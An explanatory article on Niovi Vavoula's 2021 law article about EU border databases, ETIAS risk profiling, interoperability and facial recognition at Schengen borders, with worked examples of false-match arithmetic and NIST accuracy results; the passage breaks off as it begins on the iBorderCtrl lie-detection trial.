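# Niovi Vavoula's "Artificial Intelligence (AI) at Schengen Borders" (2021): profiling, facial recognition and techno-solutionism

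## The article, the EU border databases and the idea of techno-solutionism

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) at Schengen Borders* (2021) is a law article by Niovi Vavoula about the European Union's databases on foreigners and the AI tools the EU is building into them. The Schengen area is the group of European states that have abolished routine checks at their shared borders and apply common rules at their external borders. Someone who has crossed the external border can usually travel on without meeting another guard, so since the 1990s the member states have pooled information about travellers, migrants, asylum seekers and wanted persons in central databases. Most of these databases exist to record third-country nationals, people who are not citizens of an EU member state or of a state, such as Norway, whose citizens have the same free-movement rights.

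Vavoula was at Queen Mary University of London when she wrote the article and is now at the University of Luxembourg. The *European Journal of Migration and Law* accepted it on 15 October 2021 and published it that December (volume 23, pages 457 to 484). The whole issue, edited by Sandra Mantu, covered Schengen, free movement and crises (Mantu, Guild and colleagues, 2021). Other contributors wrote about the border checks that states had reintroduced inside the Schengen area, airline passenger data and rights violations at the outer border. The Luxembourg repository provides the article's references but not its text, so the account below relies on the abstract and references. It takes fuller arguments from Vavoula's other writings, which it cites by title.

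In the abstract, Vavoula describes the databases as enabling "the datafication of mobility" and as security tools in an era when "a foreigner is risky by default". Datafication here means that a visa application or a border crossing becomes a record, which officials can search, compare with other records and reuse for other purposes. Foreigners are "risky by default" in the sense that a tourist gets a file in these systems for planning a trip, whereas police ordinarily open a file on someone because of something that person may have done.

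Vavoula argues that storing the record interferes with the right to respect for private life, the main subject of her earlier articles on the databases. In the 2021 article, she adds that a violation of that right is "merely the gateway" to violations of others, including non-discrimination and the right to challenge a decision before a court. AI enters her argument through software that rates applications for travel authorisations and visas by risk, and through the storage of facial images intended for facial recognition.

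### The six databases

The EU agency eu-LISA, based in Tallinn, runs the central systems. Vavoula's *The 'Puzzle' of EU Large-Scale Information Systems for Third-Country Nationals* traces how they grew from two in the early 2000s to a planned six, whose contents are listed below.

| Database | People covered | What it holds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS (Schengen Information System) | Wanted and missing people of any nationality; third-country nationals whom a state wants kept out or returned | Alerts, with photographs and fingerprints | Running since 1995, second version since 2013 |
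| Eurodac | Asylum seekers; people who crossed the border or stayed irregularly | Fingerprints; in the renewed version also facial images and more identity data | Running since 2003, renewed in 2026 |
| VIS (Visa Information System) | Applicants for short-stay visas, with details of their hosts or sponsors | Identity, fingerprints, photograph, purpose of travel, residence, occupation | Running |
| EES (Entry/Exit System) | Third-country nationals on short stays, with or without a visa, including those refused at the border | Identity, travel document, facial image, four fingerprints, entries and exits | Running since October 2025 |
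| ETIAS (European Travel Information and Authorisation System) | Travellers who need no visa | Answers to an online form, including addresses, education and occupation; no biometrics | Not running, no launch date |
| ECRIS-TCN (criminal records system for third-country nationals) | Third-country nationals with convictions in the EU | Identity data and biometrics, for tracing criminal records | Start planned for 2026, unconfirmed |

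When Vavoula wrote, half of the databases (the EES, ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN) existed in law but were not yet operating, so her article was largely a forecast.

The EES now offers the first real test. It began on 12 October 2025, and eu-LISA (2025) expected the states to have it fully in place by April 2026. A 150-day grace period then ended on 6 September, but Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit System* that the Commission had allowed nine states to delay full enforcement beyond that date. At the start of December, the travel industry was still calling waits "unacceptable", according to Cudahy (2026) in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*.

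Those troubles have delayed ETIAS, the scheme under which visa-free travellers must apply for permission before they leave home. AlgorithmWatch's *Visa-free travelers to the EU will undergo "risk" checks from 2023* gave November 2023 as the start date. The official website later listed the last quarter of 2026, but The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the EU had replaced that date with the words "currently not in operation". The Commission told Which?, for *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, that it had not yet set a new date. The EU wants the EES to be completely stable before ETIAS starts, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, thought a launch before 2027 unlikely.

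Eurodac has moved faster. eu-LISA (2026) scheduled the renewed version for 12 June 2026, as part of the EU's new asylum rules. eu-LISA's management board has since welcomed an "ongoing hypercare period" for the new Eurodac and the architecture that links the databases. Hypercare is the close monitoring that follows a launch, so at least part of that architecture is in use. eu-LISA's *Outlook 2026* also lists ECRIS-TCN among the planned launches.

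### What linking them adds

Two Regulations of May 2019 provide for "interoperability", the linking of the six databases so that officials can search them together and combine their records. Before that, the databases were "air-gapped" (Vavoula, 2020, *Interoperability of EU Information Systems*), and officials had to consult each one separately.

Under the new arrangement, a border guard sends one query through the European Search Portal, which passes it to every database the guard may consult and shows the answers on one screen. A shared Biometric Matching Service stores a template of each fingerprint and facial image from every system except ETIAS, which collects neither. A template is a mathematical representation of the features that an algorithm has picked out.

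The Common Identity Repository holds a file for each person containing their names, date of birth, nationality, sex, travel documents and biometrics, with a note of the database each item came from. It draws on all the systems except the SIS. A Multiple-Identity Detector looks for records that seem to belong together and gives each link a colour. White means the identity is clear, green that two different people have similar data, yellow that the link is unresolved, and red that someone is using identities fraudulently. The Regulations also set up a central repository for reporting and statistics, which uses anonymised data to produce figures across the systems.

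Vavoula first argues that words like "component" and "repository" hide the creation of new databases, above all an identity file on practically every foreigner with an administrative or criminal link to the EU. The official answer is that nobody gains access to a database that was closed to them before, but she calls this one side of the story because the data acquire new uses. Where national law allows it, police can fingerprint a person who has no credible document or refuses to cooperate, and check the prints against the repository. Investigators of serious crime can check, without prior authorisation, whether a person appears in any of the linked databases, and need permission only to open the full record.

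Her argument is stronger on this point. A match in Eurodac alone gives an officer reason to think that the person once sought asylum or came to notice as an irregular migrant, before any safeguard on the full file applies. The Commission's own earlier position also supports her. In 2010 it rejected an overarching EU information system as a "gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy and data protection. As she concedes, that warning concerned a single system built from scratch. The repository leaves the underlying databases in place, but she contends that the difference is small.

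Linking databases can also exclude people without profiling them. The Austrian institute oiip describes travellers who lose an authorisation or are turned away by airlines because of how systems assemble and match the data about them.

### Solutionism and the gaps of 2015

The writer Evgeny Morozov made "solutionism" a term of criticism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He borrowed the word from architecture and urban planning and used it for the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. Solutionists settle on an answer before finding out whether the problem can be solved that way. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Efficiency and Madness* traces this habit back more than a century, to a technocratic belief that enough information and the right mechanisms could solve every problem.

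Vavoula uses "techno-solutionism" in her title but not in her abstract, though her references help clarify what it means. They begin with Philippe Bonditti on biometrics, Michiel Besters and Frans Brom on "greedy" information technology, and Ben Hayes on Europe's security industry. She cites the same three works in the opening pages of her *Puzzle* article, where she describes technology as the "servant mistress of politics" (Bonditti's phrase) and writes that governments try out controversial techniques on migrants and refugees first. In this context, techno-solutionism means relying too heavily on technology to solve long-standing political or administrative problems.

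Vavoula's history of the databases illustrates what she means by techno-solutionism. The Commission first considered ETIAS alongside the EES in 2008 and shelved it in 2011, saying that its likely contribution to security would not "justify the collection of personal data at such a scale". In 2013 it proposed an EES without biometrics or police access, because of doubts about proportionality, and later withdrew the proposal. Both projects returned after the terrorist attacks of 2015, and the EES now included fingerprints, facial images and police access. The Commission had praised the separation of the databases in 2010 as good for privacy, but it was now described as a source of "blind spots", and gaps in information were treated as gaps in security.

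Such a gap depends on which databases already exist. Visa-free travellers stood out as unrecorded once the VIS recorded everyone who needed a visa. Vavoula told AlgorithmWatch more bluntly that the Commission notices a group that no system covers and concludes "so we need to make another system". She called the expansion "one hundred percent a political exercise" and said it was driven by the rightward turn in migration policy around 2015 and by pressure to keep up with the United States and Australia. An anonymous engineer at one of eu-LISA's contractors told the same outlet that for most people at an industry conference ETIAS was "just about money". This is only one source, but the comment is awkward for the agency.

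The reversal on ETIAS is weaker evidence than it may seem. Between 2011 and 2016 the EU had lifted the visa requirement for numerous countries and had suffered attacks, so a Commission acting in good faith might also have changed its mind. The order of events is better evidence, because the EES and ETIAS proposals already contained provisions for interoperability before the EU had decided to have it. In September 2015 a Council document also raised the idea of recording EU citizens in the EES. The governments set that idea aside because they could not find a legal basis that left free movement intact. Foreigners had no such right, which fits the claim that they are treated as risky by default.

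### The official case, and how to test it

The Commission and eu-LISA defend the systems on practical grounds. They expect the EES to automate border checks, find people who overstay and expose the misuse of travel documents. eu-LISA promises that the new Eurodac will bring "faster screening procedures and more reliable identification processes". The Commission also complained in 2016 that national authorities worked from inconsistent databases and had unequal access to them. With common records and rules, a traveller should get the same answer in Lisbon as in Warsaw. A European Parliament study that Vavoula cites gives some support to the case for these systems. According to IEU Monitoring's summary, the study finds that AI at borders could improve efficiency and fraud detection, but also carries risks of inaccuracy, bias and unlawful profiling.

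The early figures on speed are bad. Processing time rose from 20 to 90 seconds per passenger, and Prague had queues of 150 minutes on the first day of full enforcement, as Corry (2026) reported in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*. But the first visit takes longer because the guard has to create a file. The EES normally keeps that file for three years, so a returning traveller should need only a check against it. If repeat visitors still take more than the old 20 seconds once most regular travellers have enrolled, the system will have failed to deliver the promised speed.

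Consistency would show up in refusals. If the systems work as the Commission hopes, similar applicants should face more similar refusal rates from one state to another than they did before. (Uniform decisions could still be uniformly unfair, which is a separate question.)

The useful numbers on identity fraud would be how many of the Multiple-Identity Detector's yellow links turn out on inspection to be fraud, how many are harmless, and how many of the frauds the VIS or Eurodac would have caught on its own. The last number matters most because Vavoula argues that the separate systems could already identify people without a common repository.

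None of these figures would settle whether the expansion was political, because a political project can still work. How the EU responds to poor results is better evidence. eu-LISA's board adopted its interoperability plan for 2027–2028 in November 2025, barely a month after the EES had started and long before its results could be judged. According to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026), the plan extends facial recognition to the SIS and Eurodac. That looks like expansion regardless of results, although IT agencies have to plan years ahead. The postponement of ETIAS points the other way, because failures in one system delayed the next, though so far they have changed its timetable and not its design.

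## How applications are matched against databases and profiled

That design is already law, so we can follow an application through ETIAS even though the scheme has not yet received any. Brazilians need no visa for a short stay, so a 24-year-old hotel worker in São Paulo who wants to spend two weeks in Lisbon, for example, would apply online for a travel authorisation.

### From the form to the decision

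On the ETIAS form, applicants give their personal details, education and occupation (chosen from a fixed list of job groups), and report any criminal convictions, journeys to war or conflict zones, and past orders to leave a country. ETIAS also records their IP addresses, which could reveal where they were when they applied.

*Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Karaiskou and Vavoula, 2026) describes how the software first compares the applicant's details automatically with existing records to find people whom the authorities already know. This step, called data matching, searches the other EU information systems, Europol's data and two Interpol databases, one of lost and stolen travel documents and one of documents linked to Interpol notices. It also searches a new ETIAS watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or serious crime, or thought likely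 to commit it.

Algorithmic profiling is meant to find people whom the authorities don't already know. It uses patterns in past data to predict the risk a person poses from traits they share with others. The ETIAS screening rules do this by comparing each application with a set of risk indicators. An indicator is a combination of traits, such as age range, sex, nationality, residence and occupation, that officials treat as a sign of a security, irregular-migration or epidemic risk.

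A match with a record, a watchlist entry or a screening rule is called a hit. If there are no hits, ETIAS issues the authorisation automatically and no official sees the file. A hit sends the application to the ETIAS Central Unit in Warsaw, part of the EU border agency Frontex. The unit was hiring staff for round-the-clock shifts when AlgorithmWatch reported on it. It checks whether the hit is correct and, if so, forwards the file to a national unit. For a database hit, this is the unit of the state that supplied the data.

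The national unit must refuse the application if the hit corresponds to certain SIS alerts. In all other cases it must assess the applicant individually, and it may ask her for documents or, exceptionally, an interview. If it refuses, it emails her a standard form with grounds from a fixed list. ETIAS therefore automates approvals but not refusals. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska point out in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the border guard still decides whether to admit a traveller with an authorisation, and that an authorisation can carry a flag that leads to further checks on arrival.

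The Central Unit's check is much more useful for a database hit than for a profiling hit. When a database produces a hit, an official can compare the two records and find that they belong to different people. A profiling hit leaves little to check, because an applicant who matches a screening rule, such as one for hotel workers in their twenties from São Paulo, matches it whether or not she poses a risk. Only the national unit assesses whether she does.

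Applicants for Schengen visas will go through a similar process under the revised VIS rules, but officials will examine every file. Even when there is no hit, the consulate will consider the purpose of the trip and whether the applicant can pay for it. National authorities, rather than Frontex, will verify hits. The risk indicators leave out education and add the country of destination, the country of first entry and the purpose of travel. Officials could use these additions to build rules about suspicious routes. Visa files will also go through biometric matching.

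### How officials make the screening rules

Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, the law that created ETIAS, defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The Commission defines the risks in general terms, then specifies particular ones in a further legal act. The Central Unit uses these specific risks to build the indicators, after consulting a Screening Board.

The Commission relies mainly on statistics. EES data will show which groups of travellers have abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal at the border, and ETIAS data will show which have abnormal rates of refused applications. Combined data from the two systems will show whether particular answers on the application form are correlated with later overstaying. Member states can add their own evidence, and health bodies supply information on disease outbreaks.

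Suppose the EES showed that 2% of visa-free visitors overstay, but that 8% of men aged 18 to 25 from one country do. The Commission could name overstaying by this group as a specific risk, and the Central Unit could write an indicator that combines the age range, sex and nationality. Every later applicant with those traits would produce a hit, including the 92% who would leave on time if the overstay rate stayed the same. Karaiskou and Vavoula object that such a correlation gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue, and that it holds other people's conduct against applicants.

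They also warn of self-fulfilling prophecies. The danger is greater with refusal statistics than with overstay statistics, because a refusal is an official's decision rather than something the traveller did, and Article 33 allows refused ETIAS applications to shape the next definition of risk. A group that the rules single out will get more scrutiny and so, probably, more refusals, which then become evidence that the group is risky. Overstay figures are less circular, but they can be inaccurate. The EES raises an alert when a permitted stay has run out and no exit is on record, so a traveller whose departure went unrecorded looks like an overstayer. While some states are still applying the EES only in part, its statistics may well include many such people.

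Frontex also planned to ask member states which indicators their border guards had used when turning away visa-free travellers, according to AlgorithmWatch. Some states may keep no such statistics, and Vavoula told the outlet that anecdotes from guards might take their place. Article 33 requires "factual and evidence-based elements", so the Commission would have grounds to reject anecdotes alone. A Frontex officer had also suggested that ETIAS would have flagged travellers from countries with many cases during Covid-19. Vavoula replied that the law covers epidemics but not pandemics, which is a weaker objection because Article 33 lists outbreaks reported by the World Health Organization among the permitted sources.

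### Whether the screening rules are AI

None of the laws on the databases uses the term "artificial intelligence", so scholars have had to work out whether it applies. In *Travel authorization in the EU*, published by openDemocracy in 2020, Vavoula and the legal scholar Elspeth Guild wrote that the ETIAS algorithm "will require machine learning" to pick out suspect applications from the statistics. Derave and colleagues likewise present ETIAS as an example of the EU using AI for its own purposes.

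By 2026, Karaiskou and Vavoula were inferring the use of AI from surrounding documents. An unpublished eu-LISA report of 2022 describes how AI tools could search the central statistics repository for traits that risky groups of travellers share. A 2021 report by Europol and Frontex envisages risk-assessment tools built on the same repository "with the support of AI". Both reports are good evidence that the agencies want such tools, but they do not establish that anyone has built them.

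Separating how the rules are made from how they are applied removes some of the uncertainty about the role of AI. A spreadsheet could compare an application with a finished list of trait combinations, without any AI. Machine learning would be useful for finding those combinations in millions of travel records, though an analyst using ordinary statistics could find some of them too. The use of machine learning therefore seems likely, but not necessarily required.

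In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited automation in a similar system, which national authorities use to screen airline passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The directive governing that system allows them to use "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weighting, without human intervention or review. It added that it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had picked someone out. Human review could then become redundant, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to challenge the result in court.

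The judgment concerns airline data, and its argument from the word "pre-determined" relies on the wording of that directive. The argument from opacity applies more easily to ETIAS, because ETIAS also depends on human review and its applicants have the same right to a remedy. The ruling stops short of banning machine learning altogether, and seems to allow a program that searches past data and proposes indicators, as long as officials choose the indicators and control any changes.

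### How many hits would be wrong

AlgorithmWatch reported that Frontex expected ETIAS to select 5% of applicants for manual review. Since every hit leads to a review, this figure should include hits from databases, the watchlist and profiling.

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply, 100 of whom are real risks, and ETIAS flags 50,000 applicants, including 50 of the real risks. It has then wrongly flagged 49,950 people and automatically approved the other 50 real risks. Reviewers would find one real risk in every 1,000 flagged files. Even if the 50,000 flagged applicants included all 100 real risks, 49,900 people would still be flagged wrongly.

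The flag is informative in this example, since a flagged applicant is ten times as likely to be a real risk as an applicant picked at random (1 in 1,000 against 1 in 10,000). Most flags are wrong because real risks are so rare, and the assumed number of real risks suits terrorism better than overstaying. If 10,000 of the million applicants were going to overstay and ETIAS flagged half of them, 45,000 of the 50,000 flags would still be wrong, but reviewers would find a genuine case in one file in ten, on average, instead of one in 1,000.

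According to a Commission document cited by the Court of Justice of the European Union, at least five out of six people identified by airline passenger screening in 2018 and 2019 proved to be false matches on individual review. These figures combine database matches with profiling, so they cannot show how profiling performs by itself. The Court called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" but still accepted the screening as a suitable means of fighting terrorism and serious crime, because it had identified some passengers who did present a risk. The Court held that the screening's suitability depends essentially on whether officials check the results properly.

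### Unreliable records

The officials who check ETIAS hits will often have bad data to work with. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that found many inaccuracies in the VIS and SIS, including misspelt names and the wrong sex or nationality. In Eurodac, officials cannot alter a registration number, so they correct a mistake by registering the person again, which leaves two records that will both match. Courts have already overturned decisions that relied on incorrect Eurodac records. eu-LISA runs monthly automated quality checks on some SIS alerts. Guild and Vavoula report that the European Court of Auditors still concluded in 2019 that national authorities were not doing enough about quality problems.

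The Central Unit has a fair chance of catching a misspelling or a confused identity, but a correct match with an alert that should never have existed is harder to deal with. According to Guild and Vavoula, France seems to have entered SIS alerts for discreet checks "en masse" after the terrorist attacks of 2015. Under these alerts, officers gather information on a person without letting them know. A hit would correctly link the applicant to the record even if France had little reason to suspect that person. The file then goes to the state that supplied the data, whose officials are the best placed to see how weak the grounds for the alert were but also the most likely to defend them.

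Some governments have abused Interpol notices to pursue opponents abroad, according to a 2019 study for the European Parliament that Karaiskou and Vavoula cite. A dissident might therefore be unable to reach the EU and claim asylum because the government she is fleeing has accused her. Guild and Vavoula have a similar fear about the ETIAS watchlist, and mention Uighurs and Hong Kong campaigners whom Beijing calls terrorists. This seems less likely, because the watchlist draws on information from Europol and the member states, so a European authority would first have to adopt Beijing's accusation.

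### Discrimination through permitted traits

The objection to profiling itself would remain even if the records were accurate. The European Parliament and Council allowed indicators that combine traits such as nationality, city of residence and education, but officials must never base them on information that reveals, among other things, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinion, property, disability or sexual orientation. Officials also may not base an indicator solely on sex or age, but Article 33 has no such rule for nationality.

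Guild and Vavoula call these provisions contradictory, since a city of residence will often reveal ethnicity, and education and occupation will often point to property. They also suggest that sex may often indicate sexual orientation, which is hard to follow. An address in a small town where nearly everyone belongs to one minority would reveal a lot about a resident's ethnicity, but an address in a city as mixed as São Paulo reveals little. Combinations of traits can also reveal more than any single trait. Karaiskou and Vavoula make the point better by arguing that nationality, together with age range, sex, city and occupation, can stand in for social origin.

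Article 33 bans indicators based on information "revealing" ethnic origin, which ought to rule out using the small town as an indicator. The Court of Justice of the European Union read the airline directive in a similar way and held that neutrally worded criteria must not put people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage. But the ETIAS form does not ask for ethnicity, so the Central Unit cannot directly check whether an indicator flags one ethnic group more than another. The Court also allowed authorities to consider how passengers behave when they prepare for and take a flight, whereas the ETIAS indicators cover only who the applicants are, where they live and what they do for a living.

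As another safeguard, the Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months, and the Central Unit must assess each indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards. This should remove outdated indicators. It is less likely to remove a bias, because if the review relies on the same refusal statistics, they will appear to confirm it.

Britain has already abandoned a comparable tool, a "streaming" algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants brought a legal challenge, in part over racial discrimination, and in August 2020 the Home Secretary withdrew the algorithm instead of defending it in court. Karaiskou and Vavoula write that this tool and a New Zealand one for prioritising deportations were "found to be discriminatory". That overstates the British case, because the algorithm was withdrawn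 before a court could decide. The withdrawal suggests that ministers doubted their legal position, but it does not show how often the algorithm treated people unfairly, and the ETIAS rules may do better or worse.

### How much human review can catch

The remaining safeguard is that neither an ETIAS national unit nor a visa authority may decide automatically on the basis of a profiling hit. Karaiskou and Vavoula find a gap in it, because the rules do not require officials to consider facts about the applicant in their individual assessment. An official could therefore refuse an application after only looking at the profile and agreeing with it.

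Karaiskou and Vavoula also cite experiments on how people use automated advice, including work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on public sector decisions. These found that people tend to interpret information in line with their existing biases, especially when automated advice agrees with them, and to disregard contrary signs, not that they simply obey the advice. If ETIAS officials behave like this, a hit will do the most harm to applicants from groups they already distrust, and the safeguard will be weakest for those most at risk of discrimination.

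Reviewers rejected at least five out of six airline matches, which is some evidence that they don't always defer to the system. But the matches they confirm go to other authorities for further examination, which gives reviewers a reason to drop weak cases. By contrast, a national unit that refuses an ETIAS application can close the file, and only the traveller has a reason to reopen it.

Visa decisions would make a better test, because officials will examine every application whether or not there is a hit. If an indicator covered people aged 18 to 25, researchers could compare refusal rates for otherwise similar applicants aged 25 and 26. A sharp drop between the two ages would suggest that the hit itself was changing decisions. ETIAS cannot provide this comparison, because it approves applicants without a hit before any official sees them.

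## Facial images and the move towards facial recognition

Since ETIAS collects no photographs, the hotel worker from São Paulo would first have her picture taken at the airport in Lisbon, where a border guard has to create her EES file. Under the EES Regulation's chapter on *Entry and use of data by competent authorities*, the guard must take the picture live. The guard may copy the image from her passport chip only in exceptional cases, when a live picture cannot meet the quality standard.

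### From a photograph to a match

Dumbrava (2021), in *Artificial intelligence at EU borders*, describes how the software typically works. It finds the face in the picture, uses landmarks such as the eyes to bring the face to a standard position, and extracts the features it will compare. The result is a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the software on many photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

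To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates. Light, pose and age change a picture, so even two images of the same person rarely score as identical. The operator therefore has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a match. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches between different people, while raising it makes the software miss more genuine matches.

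A false match rate matters more in some kinds of search than in others. The EES Regulation's *General provisions* define verification as a one-to-one check of a claimed identity, and identification as a search of many people's data to find out who someone is.

Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. An impostor who presents someone else's passport faces a single comparison, so he has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. Now suppose that police search 50 million records for a man who is not among them. The software makes 50 million comparisons and can be expected to return about 50 false matches, all of them innocent people. A stricter threshold, with one false match in a billion comparisons, would reduce that to about one false match in every 20 such searches, but the police would also miss more people who really were in the database. (The calculation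 assumes that every pair of strangers is equally easy to confuse, which is untrue, as the tests below show.)

Verification also burdens honest travellers when it fails to recognise them. Dumbrava reports that the VIS handled 17 million one-to-one fingerprint checks in 2019. If a face system with the same traffic failed to match 1% of genuine travellers, 170,000 people would have to convince an officer of their identity.

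### Images first, searches later

Karaiskou and Vavoula restate Vavoula's 2021 claim that the growing collection of facial images, for identification as well as verification, "foreshadows the introduction of facial recognition technology at EU borders" and inside the member states. The laws make the databases future-proof, so the EU will already have the images when it decides to search them.

Vavoula has a good precedent in the SIS's use of fingerprints. According to Dumbrava, the SIS could store fingerprints from the start, but officers could use them only to confirm the identity of someone they had already found by name or other written details. In 2015 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that the search technology was ready, and in 2018 eu-LISA switched on searches by fingerprint alone. New laws then obliged states to run such a search whenever they could not establish a person's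 identity in another way. Adoption was slower than the legal change. In 2018 only about 0.005% of SIS searches went through the fingerprint system, and in 2020 only 17 countries made biometric searches.

Facial images in the SIS are following the same route. The law allows facial recognition once the technology is ready, and the Joint Research Centre concluded in 2019 that it was. But readiness is a technical test that does not establish whether the police or border guards need the searches.

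In July 2021, Dumbrava found that no EU information system yet used automated face recognition, although every system except ETIAS was expected to process facial images. The situation has changed unevenly since then.

| Database | Facial images in 2021 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | In about 30% of alerts | Face searches planned; no date announced by March |
| VIS | About 68 million photographs (2019) | Connected to the matching service; states due to adopt the revised system by early 2030 |
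| Eurodac | None; proposal pending | Facial images since June |
| EES | Not yet running | Live image for each traveller, with gaps in practice |
| ECRIS-TCN | Not yet running; images planned | Not yet confirmed as running |
| ETIAS | None planned | None planned |

The biggest change is the shared Biometric Matching Service, which eu-LISA launched for the VIS and the EES in May 2025. EIG Law's *EU Commission Announces Shared Biometric Matching Service* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's announcement, says it enables facial recognition "for the first time". Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable biometric matching service for border control* reports that the service held 400 million fingerprint and face templates at its launch. According to *Roadmap for interoperability*, eu-LISA says the service uses AI to make matching faster and more accurate, and the budget for the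 facial recognition system alone was €300 million.

A common service also makes it easier to extend facial recognition. Once one engine can match faces, the EU can add face searches to another database without building a new engine, and after spending €300 million it has a reason to do so.

Eurodac shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system only stores facial images or also searches them. In *New Eurodac enters operation*, eu-LISA says that the system can "process both fingerprints and facial images" and was "designed with future developments in mind". eu-LISA (2026) called the June launch a "first phase". These statements don't establish that asylum officials can already search by face. However, Eurodac is now storing facial images, which is the part of the process that Vavoula asked her readers to notice.

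Vavoula's future-proof claim fits the SIS, where the law already provides for facial searches, better than it fits ordinary border checks in the EES. Under the EES chapter on *Use of the EES by other authorities*, border and immigration authorities who want to identify someone must search with fingerprints, either alone or together with a facial image. They cannot search with a facial image alone. The EU could amend this restriction, but it would have to do so openly, through new legislation. Police access has separate rules.

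*Roadmap for interoperability* reports that the Prüm II Regulation, which links national police databases across Europe, will also allow searches by facial image from mid-2027 and will connect its central router to the matching service. Vavoula objected to this plan before she wrote the article. Biometric Update's *EU police face biometrics system debated by lawmakers* reports that she warned a European Parliament committee about false positives, particularly for ethnic minorities, and her *EU-wide facial recognition forensics & its drawbacks* (2020) discussed the plan's effects on privacy and non-discrimination. These police searches are one-to-many, so the arithmetic for the 50 million records applies to them directly.

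### What happens at the border

Some European airports used facial recognition before any EU database offered it. Automated gates compare a live image of the traveller with the one on the passport chip. Dumbrava points out that they can do this without storing the live image, and mentions gates in Italy and Portugal. The Entry/Exit System (EES) stores the image, so a guard can compare the traveller's face with their file on their next trip.

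Those gates weaken the argument that checking identities requires a central store of faces. A central store does let the authorities recognise a person who comes back under another name, which they cannot do with a chip. Whether that justifies keeping everyone's picture depends on how many such people there are and how many of them fingerprint checks would miss.

For now, the EES does not collect every traveller's facial image. eu-LISA said in *Entry/Exit System successfully connected across Europe* that biometric collection was possible from the first day but that border posts would phase it in. Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that by the summer of 2026 authorities were switching the system off when travellers overwhelmed it, which left passengers without biometric records. In *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*,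 Liang (2026) describes the extra time for nine states as informal permission to delay indefinitely, after Brussels had insisted there would be no extension.

The queues may become an argument for more facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch's *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* describes research into "biometrics on the move", which would capture faces and other traits at a distance, without the traveller's cooperation. Using it to shorten the queues would be an unusually pure example of techno-solutionism, since one technology would be relieving delays that another had caused. Travellers would also no longer know when they were being photographed.

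In 2017 Belgium tested live facial recognition at Brussels Airport, checking faces against a watchlist. Dumbrava reports that the police supervisory body intervened when it discovered that the cameras had stayed active after the test ended, although they were no longer linked to a watchlist.

### The accuracy tests

Vavoula cited tests of facial recognition errors by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. NIST counted misses and false matches separately and broke both down by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

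The groups differed far more in false matches than in misses. In one-to-one tests, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. When NIST sorted people by country of birth, those from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. Women often had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than people of other ages. Several algorithms developed in China did not have higher rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs affects these rates.

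These gaps cause different harms in verification and identification. In verification, a high false-match rate mainly helps impostors, because someone from the affected group can more easily use a similar-looking person's passport. In identification, it harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10 million of the 50 million records belong to a group whose members the software confuses with one another 100 times as often as it confuses other people. A search for an unregistered member of that group would produce about 1,000 false matches from those records, instead of 10.

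The EES takes no fingerprints from children under 12, so it relies on their faces alone, even though these are among the hardest to tell apart.

The 2019 figures are out of date. NIST now runs the test continuously, and by 2025 the best algorithms missed roughly 0.1% of the people they should have found in a collection of 12 million. At the same threshold, only 0.3% of searches for people who were not in the collection produced a false match. That is about one false match in four billion comparisons, far better than the one in a million assumed above. At the newer rate, the search of 50 million records would produce a false match about once in 80 attempts. However, these results come from good frontal photographs, and false match rates in NIST's tables still differed much more between groups than miss rates did.

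The choice of supplier also matters. According to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*, the French company Idemia and Sopra Steria jointly won the contract for the matching service. In 2019 NIST named Idemia among the few developers whose one-to-many algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches between groups. This counts in the EU's favour, but NIST tested software that Idemia had submitted, and the EU's installation uses its own images and thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets specifications for image quality and for verification and identification in the EES. Error rates from the running system, separated by nationality, sex and age, would be better evidence than the contract or the specifications.

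Better accuracy therefore resolves much of Vavoula's objection about misidentification, but not her objection to storing facial images. It may even strengthen that objection, because a face database becomes more useful for tracking people as its matches become more reliable. Dumbrava likewise warns that accurate and unbiased systems can still threaten privacy.

### The lie-detection trial

Software can also be designed to infer from a face what someone is thinking, which raises a more basic accuracy problem. In the EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, which appears in Vavoula's references, a computer-generated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their faces for small movements supposed to indicate lying. The Eticas Foundation lists Greece, Latvia and Hungary as the test countries.

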